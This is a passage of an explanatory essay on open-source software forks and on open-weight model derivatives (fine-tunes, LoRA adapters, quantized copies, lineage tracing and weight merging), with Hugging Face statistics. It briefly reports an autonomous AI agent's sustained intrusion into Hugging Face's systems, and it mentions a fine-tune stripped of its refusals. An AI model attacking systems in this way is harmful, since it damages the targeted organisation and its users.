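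There is a fairly good case that the forks caused Redis to change course. The company had lost all its regular outside contributors to a rival with rich backers, and it changed course after little more than a year. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, admitted that the new licence had hurt the company's relationship with its community. Pressure also came from inside the company, as Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and had recently rejoined, had argued for an open-source licence.

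The case that a fork led Elastic to reverse its license change is weak. The company waited three and a half years to do so, and its development had not slowed. The number of employees who made ten or more changes in a year rose from 67 before the license change to 99 in the year before the reversal. Shay Banon, Elastic's founder, said that Amazon was by then fully invested in its own fork and that the confusion between the two products had mostly cleared up.

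Trollope similarly said that the restrictive licence had achieved its aim because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork. Redis and Elastic had changed their licences to stop cloud providers from selling their work, so an open-source licence was much less risky once those providers had another product to sell. The forks may therefore have made it easier for the two companies to return to open-source licences, without forcing them to.

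The restrictive licences may also have earned less than the companies hoped. Foster cites Rachel Stephens of the research firm RedMonk, who looked at several companies that had relicensed and found no evidence that the change had improved their financial results. G in the inequality above may have been close to zero, in which case even a small loss of goodwill would justify going back.

HashiCorp's case shows that a fork alone is not enough to make a steward reverse a licence change. OpenTofu, the fork of HashiCorp's Terraform, had money, a foundation and a working product within five months, but HashiCorp kept its new licence. Outsiders had made very few of the changes to HashiCorp's software, whereas they had made more than half of the changes to Redis. This difference may explain why the two companies responded differently, though there are too few cases to be sure. It fits the idea that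 a fork threatens a steward most when the people who might leave do much of the work.

### Licence changes that no fork answered

Most relicensed projects never face a lasting fork. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open-source licences since 2018. Apart from the three forks above, only OpenSearch Dashboards (from Elastic's Kibana) and OpenBao (from HashiCorp's Vault) had lasted, and both came out of the same announcements. Geerling's *Corporate Open Source is Dead* lists Cockroach Labs, Confluent and Sentry among the other companies that made such a change.

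MongoDB, a database company, started the trend in October 2018. Amazon sells DocumentDB, a separate service that works with software written for MongoDB, rather than a fork of MongoDB's program. That protected Amazon's customers but gave everyone else no open version to move to.

*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Mohammad Afzali and Link, 2026) compares the year before relicensing with the year after for MongoDB, Terraform, Kibana and Confluent's Schema Registry. It finds no mass departure of outside core contributors. Activity held steady or fell modestly, and company employees made most of the changes in both years. The paper suggests that relicensing may stall a community's growth, which a company might not notice for some time.

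Stewards can also restrict a project without touching its licence. Foster and Germonprez (2026), in *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source*, describe three recent cases:

- Perforce, which owns the server-management tool Puppet, began to publish its code less often, so that the open version stayed several releases behind the commercial one. Users responded in January 2025 with a fork called OpenVox.
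- Buoyant, which employed all the maintainers of the networking tool Linkerd, decided in February 2024 to stop giving away ready-built stable releases, though it still published the source. By October it had doubled its recurring revenue and become profitable, and it used some of the money to hire more maintainers.
- Broadcom made a similar change to Bitnami's widely used software packages in August 2025. It now charges for new versions and security updates.

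Linkerd already belonged to a neutral foundation when Buoyant made its decision, but the foundation could do little about it because everyone with the authority to publish a release worked for Buoyant. Users also might not have gained from a fork, since part of Buoyant's extra revenue went into the open project.

### What usually happens to forks

Famous cases give a distorted picture of forking, which two larger studies help correct. Robles and González-Barahona searched Wikipedia in August 2011 and found 220 software forks, only 13 of them from before 1998. They then looked up the reason for each fork.

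| Main reason | Forks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Technical disagreement, such as a refused feature | 60 | 27.3% |
| The original had stopped or might stop | 44 | 20.0% |
| Wish for more community-driven development | 29 | 13.2% |
| Legal issues, including licences | 24 | 10.9% |
| A company's commercial strategy | 20 | 9.1% |
| Differences within the team | 16 | 7.3% |
| Experiment | 5 | 2.3% |
| Not found | 22 | 10.0% |

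The categories overlap. For example, the chat program Pidgin was forked because its developers would not let users resize the box they typed in. The researchers filed this under technical reasons, but the argument had deeper causes. Even allowing for this overlap, many of these forks happened because people wanted a different program or the steward had left, not because anyone was punishing a steward for misconduct.

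Zhou and colleagues looked for rival continuations among the 47 million GitHub repositories marked as forks in June 2019. Their program picked out candidates by signs such as a changed name, pull requests from outsiders or a year of separate work, then discarded those that had sent much of their work back to the original or had attracted almost no interest. It found 15,306, or about one in 3,000. They checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes. Most of the 15,306 (14,254) started from active projects. The other 1,052 were attempts to revive inactive projects, and 632 of these attempts stayed active for more than six months.

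| Outcome | Robles and González-Barahona (218 forks) | Zhou and colleagues (14,254 forks of active projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects continued | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| The fork outlasted the original | 29.8% | 51.1% |
| The fork did not outlast the original | 13.8% | 43.9% |
| Both stopped | 8.7% | Not counted separately |
| The two merged | 3.2% | Not counted separately |

Much of the difference comes from the samples. Forks with Wikipedia articles, and the projects they came from, have usually achieved something. Most of the GitHub projects were small, and many would probably have gone quiet anyway, so outlasting one is not much of an achievement. The 29.8% also includes forks started because the original was dying. Excluding those, 21 forks outlasted a healthy original and 30 failed.

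Several of FFmpeg's developers started a fork called libav in 2011, and Debian adopted it in place of FFmpeg. But FFmpeg's remaining developers kept copying libav's improvements into their own version while adding new ones, and Debian switched back in 2015. The fork failed, but users benefited because FFmpeg's developers had responded to the competition by working harder.

Forks seldom exchange changes with the original project. In the GitHub study, only about 17% of the forks of active projects ever did so in either direction, although many owners said they wanted to. The two codebases diverge until patches from one no longer work in the other, and both sides then have to solve the same problems separately. Marlin, a program that controls 3D printers, fixed one bug two years after its fork Ultimaker had.

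More than half of the interviewed developers had made a working copy to contribute to the original project, with no plan to start a rival. When their contributions were ignored or refused, they carried on alone. A steward who ignores patches can therefore create a competitor even when no one has threatened to start one.

### What a credible fork needs

A steward has reason to worry about a fork only if its opponents could really run one. The cases suggest five conditions:

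- The licence must permit it. A company cannot withdraw an open-source licence from versions it has already published, but the fork may not use the company's later code under a restrictive licence, as HashiCorp's letter to OpenTofu made plain. Valkey has to write its own version of anything Redis adds under the new terms, whereas Redis may copy from Valkey, whose BSD licence allows it.
- The published source must be complete, including whatever is needed to build the program. Hall (2026), in *Rocky Linux Rescues OpenRadioss From Siemens' Dumpster*, reports on a new fork of OpenRadioss, a program for simulating crashes and other impacts, whose contributors have had to restore builds and missing components. For a model, the missing components would usually include the training data and much of the training code.
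- Some of the people who join must know the code, or have time to learn it. Valkey had 18 experienced contributors at the start. OpenTofu had none, and succeeded because several companies could pay their engineers to study an unfamiliar program.
- Somebody must pay for years of maintenance. Amazon funded OpenSearch and the Terraform service companies funded OpenTofu, in each case because their own businesses depended on the software. Users with no such business can rarely match that, which helps explain why so few licence changes meet with a fork.
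- The fork needs a new name, because the steward normally keeps the trademark. LibreOffice had to win recognition from nothing while Oracle held on to the OpenOffice.org name. The developers of Hudson, a tool for building and testing software, had to do the same in 2011 after Oracle claimed that name too, and called their version Jenkins. Most of the community followed them.

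## What fine-tunes, adapters and quantized copies add

Most people who copy an open-weight model want to adapt it to a task or run it on their own hardware, rather than replace its developer, and many publish the results. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative model. Derivatives are the closest equivalent in open weights to the working copies and friendly variants of software. *hf derivatives monthly*, a dataset on Hugging Face, lists about 424,000 derivatives of models from twenty developers.

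### Fine-tunes

To fine-tune a model, someone downloads its weights and collects examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand customer questions with good answers. They then continue training the model on these examples, using the same method as its developer. They change the weights only slightly at each step so that the model does not lose its earlier abilities. They then test the model on examples they held back from training and upload the complete new set of weights.

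The main obstacle to training is memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Training it commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes, because the computer must also store a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages for each weight. An ordinary graphics card has a fraction of that memory.

### Adapters

People can avoid most of this cost by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the base model as it is. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA leaves such a matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

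W′ = W + BA

Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the trainer chooses a rank of 16. Then B is 4,096 × 16, and A is 16 × 4,096.

- Weights in W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216
- Weights in B and A together: 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072
- Share: 131,072 / 16,777,216 = 0.78%

When the model runs, A reduces a list of 4,096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. The adapter can therefore shift the matrix's output in only 16 independent directions, which is enough for many tasks. The trainer sets B to zero at the start, so the model begins with its original behaviour and moves away from it gradually. A higher rank allows larger changes but requires proportionally more parameters. At rank 64, A and B together have 3.1% as many parameters as the original matrix.

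An adapter for 128 matrices of this size has 16.8 million weights and takes up about 34 megabytes, so people can email it. A company can also keep one base model in memory and switch between adapters for different customers.

An adapter is the derivative most like a patch. It is small, it records only a difference from the base model, and removing it restores the original exactly. But nobody can tell what an adapter will do by reading its numbers, so the only way to review one is to test the model with it.

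### Quantized copies

A quantized copy stores the original model's weights less precisely so that the model needs less memory. In one simple method, a program takes the weights in small blocks, divides each block by a scale chosen so that its largest weight becomes 7 or −7, and rounds to whole numbers. For a block with the weights 0.21, −0.70, 0.04 and 0.33, the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10, and the program stores 2, −7, 0 and 3. To run the model, the computer multiplies these by the scale to get the approximate weights 0.20, −0.70, 0.00 and 0.30.

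Each of these whole numbers needs 4 bits instead of 16. With one 16-bit scale for every 32 weights, the total is 4.5 bits per weight. A model with 30 billion weights then shrinks from 60 gigabytes to about 17. Consistent with this, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's summer survey of open models, says that the quantized version of Meta's Muse Glimmer, a model of about that size, takes up less than 20 gigabytes.

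Many quantized copies come in GGUF, a file format for running models on one's own computer. Converting a model to GGUF can also keep its full precision and change only the file format.

| Derivative of a model with 8 billion weights | What changes | Approximate size | Can it add an ability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Potentially every weight | 16 GB | Yes |
| LoRA adapter, rank 16, on 128 matrices | Nothing in the base; 16.8 million weights beside it | 34 MB | Yes |
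| Quantized copy, 4.5 bits per weight | The same weights, rounded | 4.5 GB | No |
| Format conversion at full precision | Only the packaging | 16 GB | No |

Quantizing does not make a model better at anything and usually makes it slightly worse, but it lets people run models they otherwise could not, on machines they control. Hugging Face used a quantized model this way in 2026, after an autonomous AI agent carried out a sustained intrusion into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safety restrictions blocked the work. They finished it on their own computers with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

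### How many derivatives there are

The most popular base models come from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 counting every model tagged "Qwen". Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, raised the narrower count to 151,448. Hugging Face published its next survey, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November. A Chinese news summary of that survey, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), puts the number at more than 170,000. Alibaba gave a much higher figure in August, when it told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives.

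| Date (2026) | Who counted | What they counted | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Hugging Face | Derivatives | Over 113,000 |
| March | Hugging Face | All models tagged "Qwen" | Over 200,000 |
| August | Hugging Face | Derivatives | 151,448 |
| August | Alibaba | Derivatives in Qwen's "ecosystem" | Over 300,000 |
| November | Hugging Face | Derivatives | Over 170,000 |

Hugging Face's last two figures are consistent. The summer report counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, and at that rate the total would have grown from 151,448 to more than 170,000 by late November. Alibaba may be using a looser definition, like the one behind the figure of 200,000, or including models on other sites. Hugging Face's count is the better one to use because Alibaba has an interest in reporting a large number.

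The breakdown by type is more informative than the total. These are the four developers with the most derivatives in *hf derivatives monthly*, which is from a different date than the counts above:

| Developer of the base models | Adapters | Fine-tunes | Quantized copies | All derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 94,320 (70%) | 28,908 (21%) | 9,564 (7%) | 134,553 |
| Google | 38,865 (52%) | 32,433 (43%) | 3,187 (4%) | 74,703 |
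| Black Forest Labs | 37,779 (97%) | 812 (2%) | 211 (1%) | 38,823 |
| Meta | 13,225 (34%) | 21,056 (54%) | 3,597 (9%) | 38,818 |

People train adapters for Black Forest Labs' image generators mostly to get a particular artistic style or subject. Most Qwen derivatives are also adapters. On this evidence, most derivatives are at least meant to change what a model does.

But the dataset probably undercounts copies that change nothing. It lists 9,564 quantized copies of Qwen models, while The AI Wire's digest of the summer report gives 28,531 conversions to the GGUF file format alone, of which Qwen published 54. If all of these conversions are among the 151,448 derivatives, they make up nearly a fifth of the total. The dataset also records no merges (models computed from the weights of several others) for any developer, although people make many. Repackaging is also growing fast. In the first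 seven months of 2026, the number of model repositories on Hugging Face rose by 21.5%, while the number marked as using GGUF rose by 464%.

In September 2026, programs that identify themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face, counting datasets and applications as well as models. Derivatives are easy to make and free to upload, so their number is a poor measure of how much anyone has improved a model.

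### Most of them go unused

Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of its 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. About 44,000 models, or 1.5% of the total, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Other published figures are less reliable. Hugging Face's March report attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most downloaded models. This looks like a misreading of Longpre and colleagues, whose 49.6% is the share for their whole sample of 2,875 models. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) attributes 95% of downloads to 0.0015% of models, which would be about thirty models. That contradicts both of the other figures.

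Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. For example, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing pieces of text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months but has only 5,156 likes. Many of those downloads must come from programs that fetch the model automatically. Longpre and colleagues found that one popular tool for running models downloads an old Meta model whenever its developers test the tool, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. The researchers therefore count each user once a day and, for many comparisons, ignore models more than a year old.

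A derivative with few downloads may still be useful. An adapter trained on one firm's documents has perhaps a dozen possible users, and a student's first fine-tune has one. Many working copies on GitHub also have few users, but some produce a patch that goes upstream. A fine-tune that nobody else uses helps only its maker, because it doesn't change the official model.

### The repackagers

The derivatives that people do download often come from intermediaries, who republish a developer's model in a more convenient form. Longpre and colleagues ranked developers by their share of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, counting only models less than a year old. The largest share, 16.4%, went to lmstudio-community, an account that publishes ready-to-run copies of other developers' models for the desktop program LM Studio. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came next with 9.6%. An account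 that repackages image and video models for the program ComfyUI had 5.4%, more than Qwen's own account at 4.6%. Two of the ten most downloaded models were 4-bit copies of small Llama and Qwen models.

These rankings depend on who gets credit for each download. When someone downloads lmstudio-community's copy of a Qwen model, Longpre and colleagues credit the download to lmstudio-community in one count and to Qwen in another. The first count shows whose files people run, including those of repackagers that may have trained nothing despite a huge share of downloads. The second shows whose training people depend on.

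Repackagers resemble Linux distributors such as Debian, and some find and fix faults in the models they handle. Other people also build on their copies. Unsloth, which publishes quantized copies of models and copies prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer report, after Qwen and Google. Many people who fine-tune a Qwen model therefore start from Unsloth's copy rather than Qwen's own.

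Large companies also repackage models. Nvidia and AMD published the most models of any companies in the first seven months of 2026, more than 200 each, and adapted many of them to run well on their own chips. AMD released no original base model with more than 100 billion weights in that time. Most American open models of that size were fine-tunes, quantized copies or other conversions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻. Many of these companies could afford to change a model substantially, but much of their work makes other developers' models faster or easier to run.

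### Family trees

Derivatives can themselves have derivatives. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped these relationships for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. People who upload a derivative can tag it with the name of its parent, and linking these tags produces a family tree.

One such tree starts with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives. Granite has eighteen direct children: five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, but one has many descendants, and the tree is now five generations deep. Most quantized copies have no derivatives, which makes sense because people run them and seldom train them further.

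Laufer and colleagues then used methods from genetics to compare parent models with the models derived from them. They treated each model's metadata (its licence, languages, task and other labels) as its DNA and measured how much the wording overlapped. Members of one family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was like the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite pattern, so the fine-tunes must be changing in the same direction. The comparison covers labels and is a poor guide to abilities, since two models with identical labels may behave quite differently.

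Derivatives tend to list fewer languages than their parent models, often only English. This may reflect what people train them for, though some uploaders probably leave the other languages out.

Model cards also became shorter from parent to child model and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. About 67% of the models had a card, and the median card was about 238 words. Unlike a kernel patch, a fine-tune needs no one's approval, so no reviewer can reject it for having an empty model card.

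### Licences that change on the way down

Laufer and colleagues also found that licences drifted from restrictive or commercial terms in parent models towards permissive and copyleft terms in their derivatives. Copyleft licences require anyone who passes on a modified version to share it on the same terms. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, tended to have descendants labelled Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence with none of Meta's conditions. The researchers had expected derivatives to keep or tighten their parent's terms.

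Some of these labels contradict the terms of the parent model. Someone who fine-tunes Llama 3 cannot cancel Meta's conditions by writing "Apache 2.0" on the result, just as OpenTofu could not have relabelled code that HashiCorp published under a restrictive licence. A company that trusts the label may break Meta's terms without knowing it, and so may anyone who builds on that company's model.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that people's preference for open source is stronger than the pressure to comply with licences. That is possible, but carelessness would produce the same pattern. If a template fills in "Apache 2.0" and the uploader never changes it, the licence drifts even though nobody preferred the new one. The growing use of templates makes this explanation at least as likely.

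The problem may shrink as people move to different base models. 华尔街见闻 reports that of the 178 Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights released in 2026, 59% used Apache 2.0 and 22% used the similarly permissive MIT licence. A derivative of a model under either licence can usually carry an Apache label without contradicting the parent's licence. American models of that size are harder to build on safely, because only 29% had an Apache or MIT licence, while 41% had custom terms and 30% stated no licence.

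### When nobody names the parent

All of these counts and trees depend on people naming the model they started from, and many do not. Some upload a model with no card and no tags. Others name only an intermediary's copy, so the original developer can't be traced if the intermediary didn't name its source. A company may also prefer not to say that it fine-tuned a competitor's model. Longpre and colleagues found the metadata so incomplete that they had annotators record which models derived from which, though only for the most downloaded models. *The ATOM Report* (2026), another survey of open models, takes its data on derivatives from Hugging Face's public data, so it probably has the same gaps.

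Researchers can often identify a model's parent from its weights. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models of the same design that were trained separately have unrelated weights at any given position. Fine-tuning, however, changes each weight only slightly. If the weights of a suspected parent and child match almost perfectly, position by position, one model almost certainly came from the other, or both came from a common ancestor.

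A LoRA fine-tune is even easier to trace to its parent. People often add BA into W and upload the result as an ordinary model. Subtracting the parent's matrix from the child's then recovers BA, which has rank at most 16 apart from rounding errors, whereas the difference between two unrelated matrices of this size would have rank about 4,096. A quantized copy is also easy to recognise, because its weights match the parent's to within a rounding step.

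Close agreement between two models does not show which came first. Upload dates help, though people sometimes publish a parent after its child. Laufer and colleagues cite work by Sclocchi and others, who found that models nearer the top of a family tree tend to have larger weights.

Checking every pair of models on Hugging Face would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons, so researchers have to narrow the candidates first, for example to models with the same number and shape of matrices. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can reorder its internal units, which scrambles the positions of the weights without changing the model's output. Researchers have to work out the new order before they can compare the weights. And if a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, the two models' weights will not resemble each other.

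Git automatically records the parent of every change in a software project, but researchers have to reconstruct the family tree of models afterwards and can never be sure it is complete.

### Do public fine-tunes beat the official models?

If open weights bring collective improvement, some public fine-tunes should be better than the models they came from, and people should be using them. Kahana and colleagues tested this on more than 2,000 models from four families, descended from Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model the same 2,500 questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. Models in the same family cost the same to run, so users who pick one with a higher score get better performance at no extra cost.

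| Family | Average model in the family | Best official version | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% |

In every model family, somebody had made a better model than the developer's own. The gains were larger on single subjects. One Llama fine-tune solved 96.0% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 83.2% for the official version. A fine-tune of the smaller Qwen model solved 89.0% of the same problems, almost matching the official model more than twice its size.

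The average upload, however, was much worse than the official version. The rankings that Kahana and colleagues report imply that the best official model beat about 95% of the models in the Qwen 7B family, 92% in the Llama family, 88% in the Qwen 3B family and 78% in the Mistral family. They describe most uploads as low-quality or broken, which is a little harsh, because somebody who fine-tunes a model to write fiction in Turkish has no reason to care about its maths score. But a fine-tune picked at random usually won't be a better general assistant than the official model.

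Some of the gains may not be real either. A score on 2,500 questions has a margin of error of one or two percentage points, and the best of several hundred scores is probably a lucky one. The gains of 0.8 and 1.6 points in the Qwen families could be mostly luck. Mistral's 14-point gain is too large for that, but large gains in mathematics may come from training on the test questions, which have been public since 2021, or on close imitations of them. A model trained this way would do well on the test without being much better at other mathematics.

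Even with these reservations, the Mistral result is good evidence that outsiders can improve a model considerably. Mistral's official version was also the weakest of the four, and the strongest, Qwen 7B, improved least. Fine-tuning by outsiders may therefore add most where the developer has done little post-training. Four families are too few to establish this, and all four are from 2023 or 2024. If this is true, outsiders will have less to add now that developers put more work into post-training.

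Users seldom find the better models. In the Qwen 3B family, the two official versions took more than 80% of downloads. Kahana and colleagues call the overlooked models "hidden gems" and found that more than 90% of them came with no test results for the tasks they were good at. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) warns against choosing a model by its downloads or likes. Good documentation is not a dependable guide either. The paper gives the example of a carefully documented model for judging the tone of a text that did not consistently beat models with poorer documentation.

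Kahana and colleagues conclude that users stay with official models because they lack information, but caution probably also plays a part. A business that switches from an official model to an anonymous upload no longer knows who made the model, what licence covers it, or who is responsible if it fails. A gain of one or two points on a test is too small to justify that risk, especially after the xz backdoor, although a gain of 14 points might be enough.

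A better search could at least remove the first obstacle. Testing every model on every question takes too much computation, so Kahana and colleagues start by giving all the models in a family the same few questions and keep only the best 100. They then test the remaining models on more questions, drop the weaker half, and repeat until one model is left. With an average of 50 questions per model, a fiftieth of the full test, the search typically found one of the best four models in the family. But a user who finds a good fine-tune this way improves only their own copy, and the next user has to search again.

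## Merging models to combine separate improvements

Two people may each improve the same model, one in mathematics and the other in medicine. In software, a maintainer could accept both changes as patches. The closest counterpart for open weights is a merge, in which a program computes one new model from the weights of several. Merging usually needs no training data or further training, so anyone who can download the fine-tuned models can try it.

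### Why weights can be averaged

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their corresponding weights. This fails for unrelated models, but it often works for two fine-tunes of the same base model, because fine-tuning changes the base model's weights only slightly.

Researchers picture this as a landscape. Each possible set of weights is a place, and the height of the ground there is the model's error. Pretraining leaves the base model on low ground, and its fine-tunes usually stop in the same valley. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two fine-tunes, the places on the straight line between them are

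(1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, with α between 0 and 1,

and the error often stays low all the way along. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) traces merging back to experiments on such valleys, in which researchers averaged several checkpoints of a model and got better results on new data.

Separately trained models have no such common ground. A model's internal units have no fixed order, and which unit does what depends on chance during training. Suppose two models each have one unit that responds to French and one that responds to German. The units' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the first model, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the second. Both models can tell the languages apart. Averaging them produces two units with weights (0.5, 0.5), which respond equally to both languages, so the averaged model cannot distinguish French from German.

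Programs can try to reorder one model's units to match the other's before averaging, but if the models differ in width or depth, many units have no counterpart. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) describes methods that can combine such models, but they tend to need extra data or training, which removes much of merging's appeal. In practice, people merge models descended from the same base model, such as two improved versions of Qwen, rather than an improved Qwen with an improved Llama.

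### Task vectors

A fine-tune's task vector is the full list of changes that training made to the base model:

τ = θ_fine-tune − θ_base

For a LoRA adapter, this is simply the product BA for each matrix. To merge n fine-tunes, a program adds up their task vectors, multiplies the sum by a chosen number λ, and adds the result to the base model:

θ_merged = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average of the fine-tunes. People can also subtract a task vector to weaken a behaviour, or add one to a newer version of the base model.

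Here is a merge of two fine-tunes of a model with only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Task vector A | +0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| Task vector B | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Merged model, λ = 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Merged model, λ = 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.65 | −0.5 |

The fine-tunes move the first weight by equal amounts in opposite directions, so merging them cancels both changes and returns the weight to its base value. If that weight mattered to both fine-tunes, the merged model loses part of what each had learned, but the program finishes without reporting a problem.

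The third weight has a different error when λ is 1. Both fine-tunes moved it to −0.5, so adding both changes overshoots to −0.7. Halving λ corrects this but also halves the change that only one person made to the second weight, so no single λ works for all three weights.

Git would have reported a conflict in the first case. When two branches change the same line in different ways, Git stops, marks the line with both versions, and waits for a person to choose. This is practical because patches are small and seldom overlap. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so two fine-tunes overlap almost everywhere, and a merging program that followed Git's rule would have to stop at nearly every weight.

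### From model soups to evolutionary search

In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced model soups, which combine versions of a model trained for the same task rather than models with different skills. Developers often train several such versions with different settings, keep the best and discard the rest. Wortsman and colleagues instead averaged the versions' weights, either using all of them or adding them one at a time and keeping only those that helped.

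Averaging works much less well when the fine-tunes are for different tasks (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination*). Ilharco and colleagues proposed Task Arithmetic as a more flexible approach. It separates each fine-tune's changes from the base model so that people can scale, add or subtract them with the formula above.

TIES, by Yadav and colleagues (2023), addresses the cancellation seen in the first weight. It keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. Then, for each weight, it finds which direction has the larger total change, discards changes in the other direction, and merges the rest. If three fine-tunes change a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, TIES merges the first two changes and drops the third, so that contributor's change to the weight is lost.

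DARE (Yu et al., 2024) aims to reduce interference between fine-tunes. It deletes most of each task vector at random and enlarges the remaining changes to keep their total about the same. If it deletes 90% of the changes, for example, it multiplies the rest by ten. The changes from two fine-tunes then overlap on only about 1% of the weights. The method relies on task vectors being so redundant that a random tenth of the changes, once enlarged, can replace the full set.

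All these methods have settings, which people mostly chose by trial and error. Akiba and colleagues automated this with an evolutionary search, in which a program makes many merges with different recipes, tests them, and varies the best recipes for the next round. The search needs many rounds of testing, and its results are limited by the quality of the test.

### Merging strangers' fine-tunes

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on fine-tunes with clearly separate tasks, but fine-tunes on a public site overlap and sometimes contradict one another. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested merging on twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. The twelve for Llama 3.2 3B included specialists in coding and mathematics, a model for controlling household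 devices, and one for judging offers on the television programme *Shark Tank*. They also included a model trained for safety and another whose maker had removed its tendency to refuse requests.

For each base model, the researchers drew 15 random groups of each size (two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes), merged each group, and also merged all twelve. They ran every result through sixteen standard tests, mostly questions on science, medicine, common sense and reasoning. They compared six methods:

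- Task Arithmetic and TIES, as described above.
- Model Stock, which places the merged model between the base model and the average of the fine-tunes, and closer to the base the more the fine-tunes disagree.
- TSV-Merge, which breaks each matrix of changes into its main directions, keeps the strongest, and adjusts them so that different fine-tunes' directions do not overlap.
- Iso-C, which gives every direction in the combined changes equal strength.
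- Subspace Boosting, which strengthens only the weaker directions. The researchers added it to both Task Arithmetic and TIES.

The table gives the average gain over the base model in percentage points, and in brackets the share of merges that beat the base model.

| Method | Two fine-tunes | Six fine-tunes | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Arithmetic | −0.02 (49%) | +0.74 (100%) | +1.02 (100%) |
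| Task Arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 (23%) | −0.37 (63%) | +1.07 (100%) |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 (72%) | +0.31 (97%) | +0.36 (100%) |
| TIES | +0.11 (78%) | +0.18 (87%) | +0.13 (75%) |
| Model Stock | +0.02 (53%) | +0.09 (82%) | +0.13 (100%) |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 (22%) | −2.04 (8%) | −2.36 (0%) |
| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Only Task Arithmetic, the oldest and simplest of the six methods, gave reliable gains of any size. Merging all twelve fine-tunes with it raised scores above the base model's by between 0.74 points (Qwen3 8B) and 1.56 points (Llama 3.1 8B). These gains are modest, but most of the fine-tunes were weak to begin with. Only a quarter of them beat their base model on these tests, and the average one scored 1.11 points lower.

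Hitit and colleagues also report that Task Arithmetic beat the best single fine-tune in three of the four families. This is doubtful because their figures conflict. They score the best Qwen3 4B fine-tune at 54.5%, below the base model's 55.3%, yet report that a quarter of the Qwen3 4B fine-tunes beat the base model. The fine-tune they used for comparison therefore cannot have been the best one. Qwen3 8B has the same problem, and in both Llama families some fine-tunes also outscored the supposed best. Merging may still have beaten the best fine-tune in some families, but these figures don't establish it.

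The explanation for Task Arithmetic's success is rather deflating. The researchers used MergeKit, a popular merging program, with a setting that divides the sum of the task vectors by their number. Their "Task Arithmetic" was in effect plain averaging. The task vectors turned out to be nearly at right angles to one another, meaning that the fine-tunes had changed the model in unrelated directions. If n such vectors each have length L, then

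length of their sum = L√n
length of their average = L/√n

For twelve fine-tunes, the sum of the task vectors is about 3.5 times as long as one task vector, and the average is about 0.29 times as long. An average therefore stays close to the base model, where there is little risk of losing accuracy. When the researchers added the full changes instead of averaging them, accuracy fell quickly as λ grew. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the weights much further from the base model, and they performed worst.

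Each fine-tune contributes only a twelfth of its changes to the merged Llama model, so the model stays close to its base but is unlikely to have kept much of any one specialist's skill. The sixteen tests measured general ability, not whether the model could still control household devices.

### Which skills survive a merge

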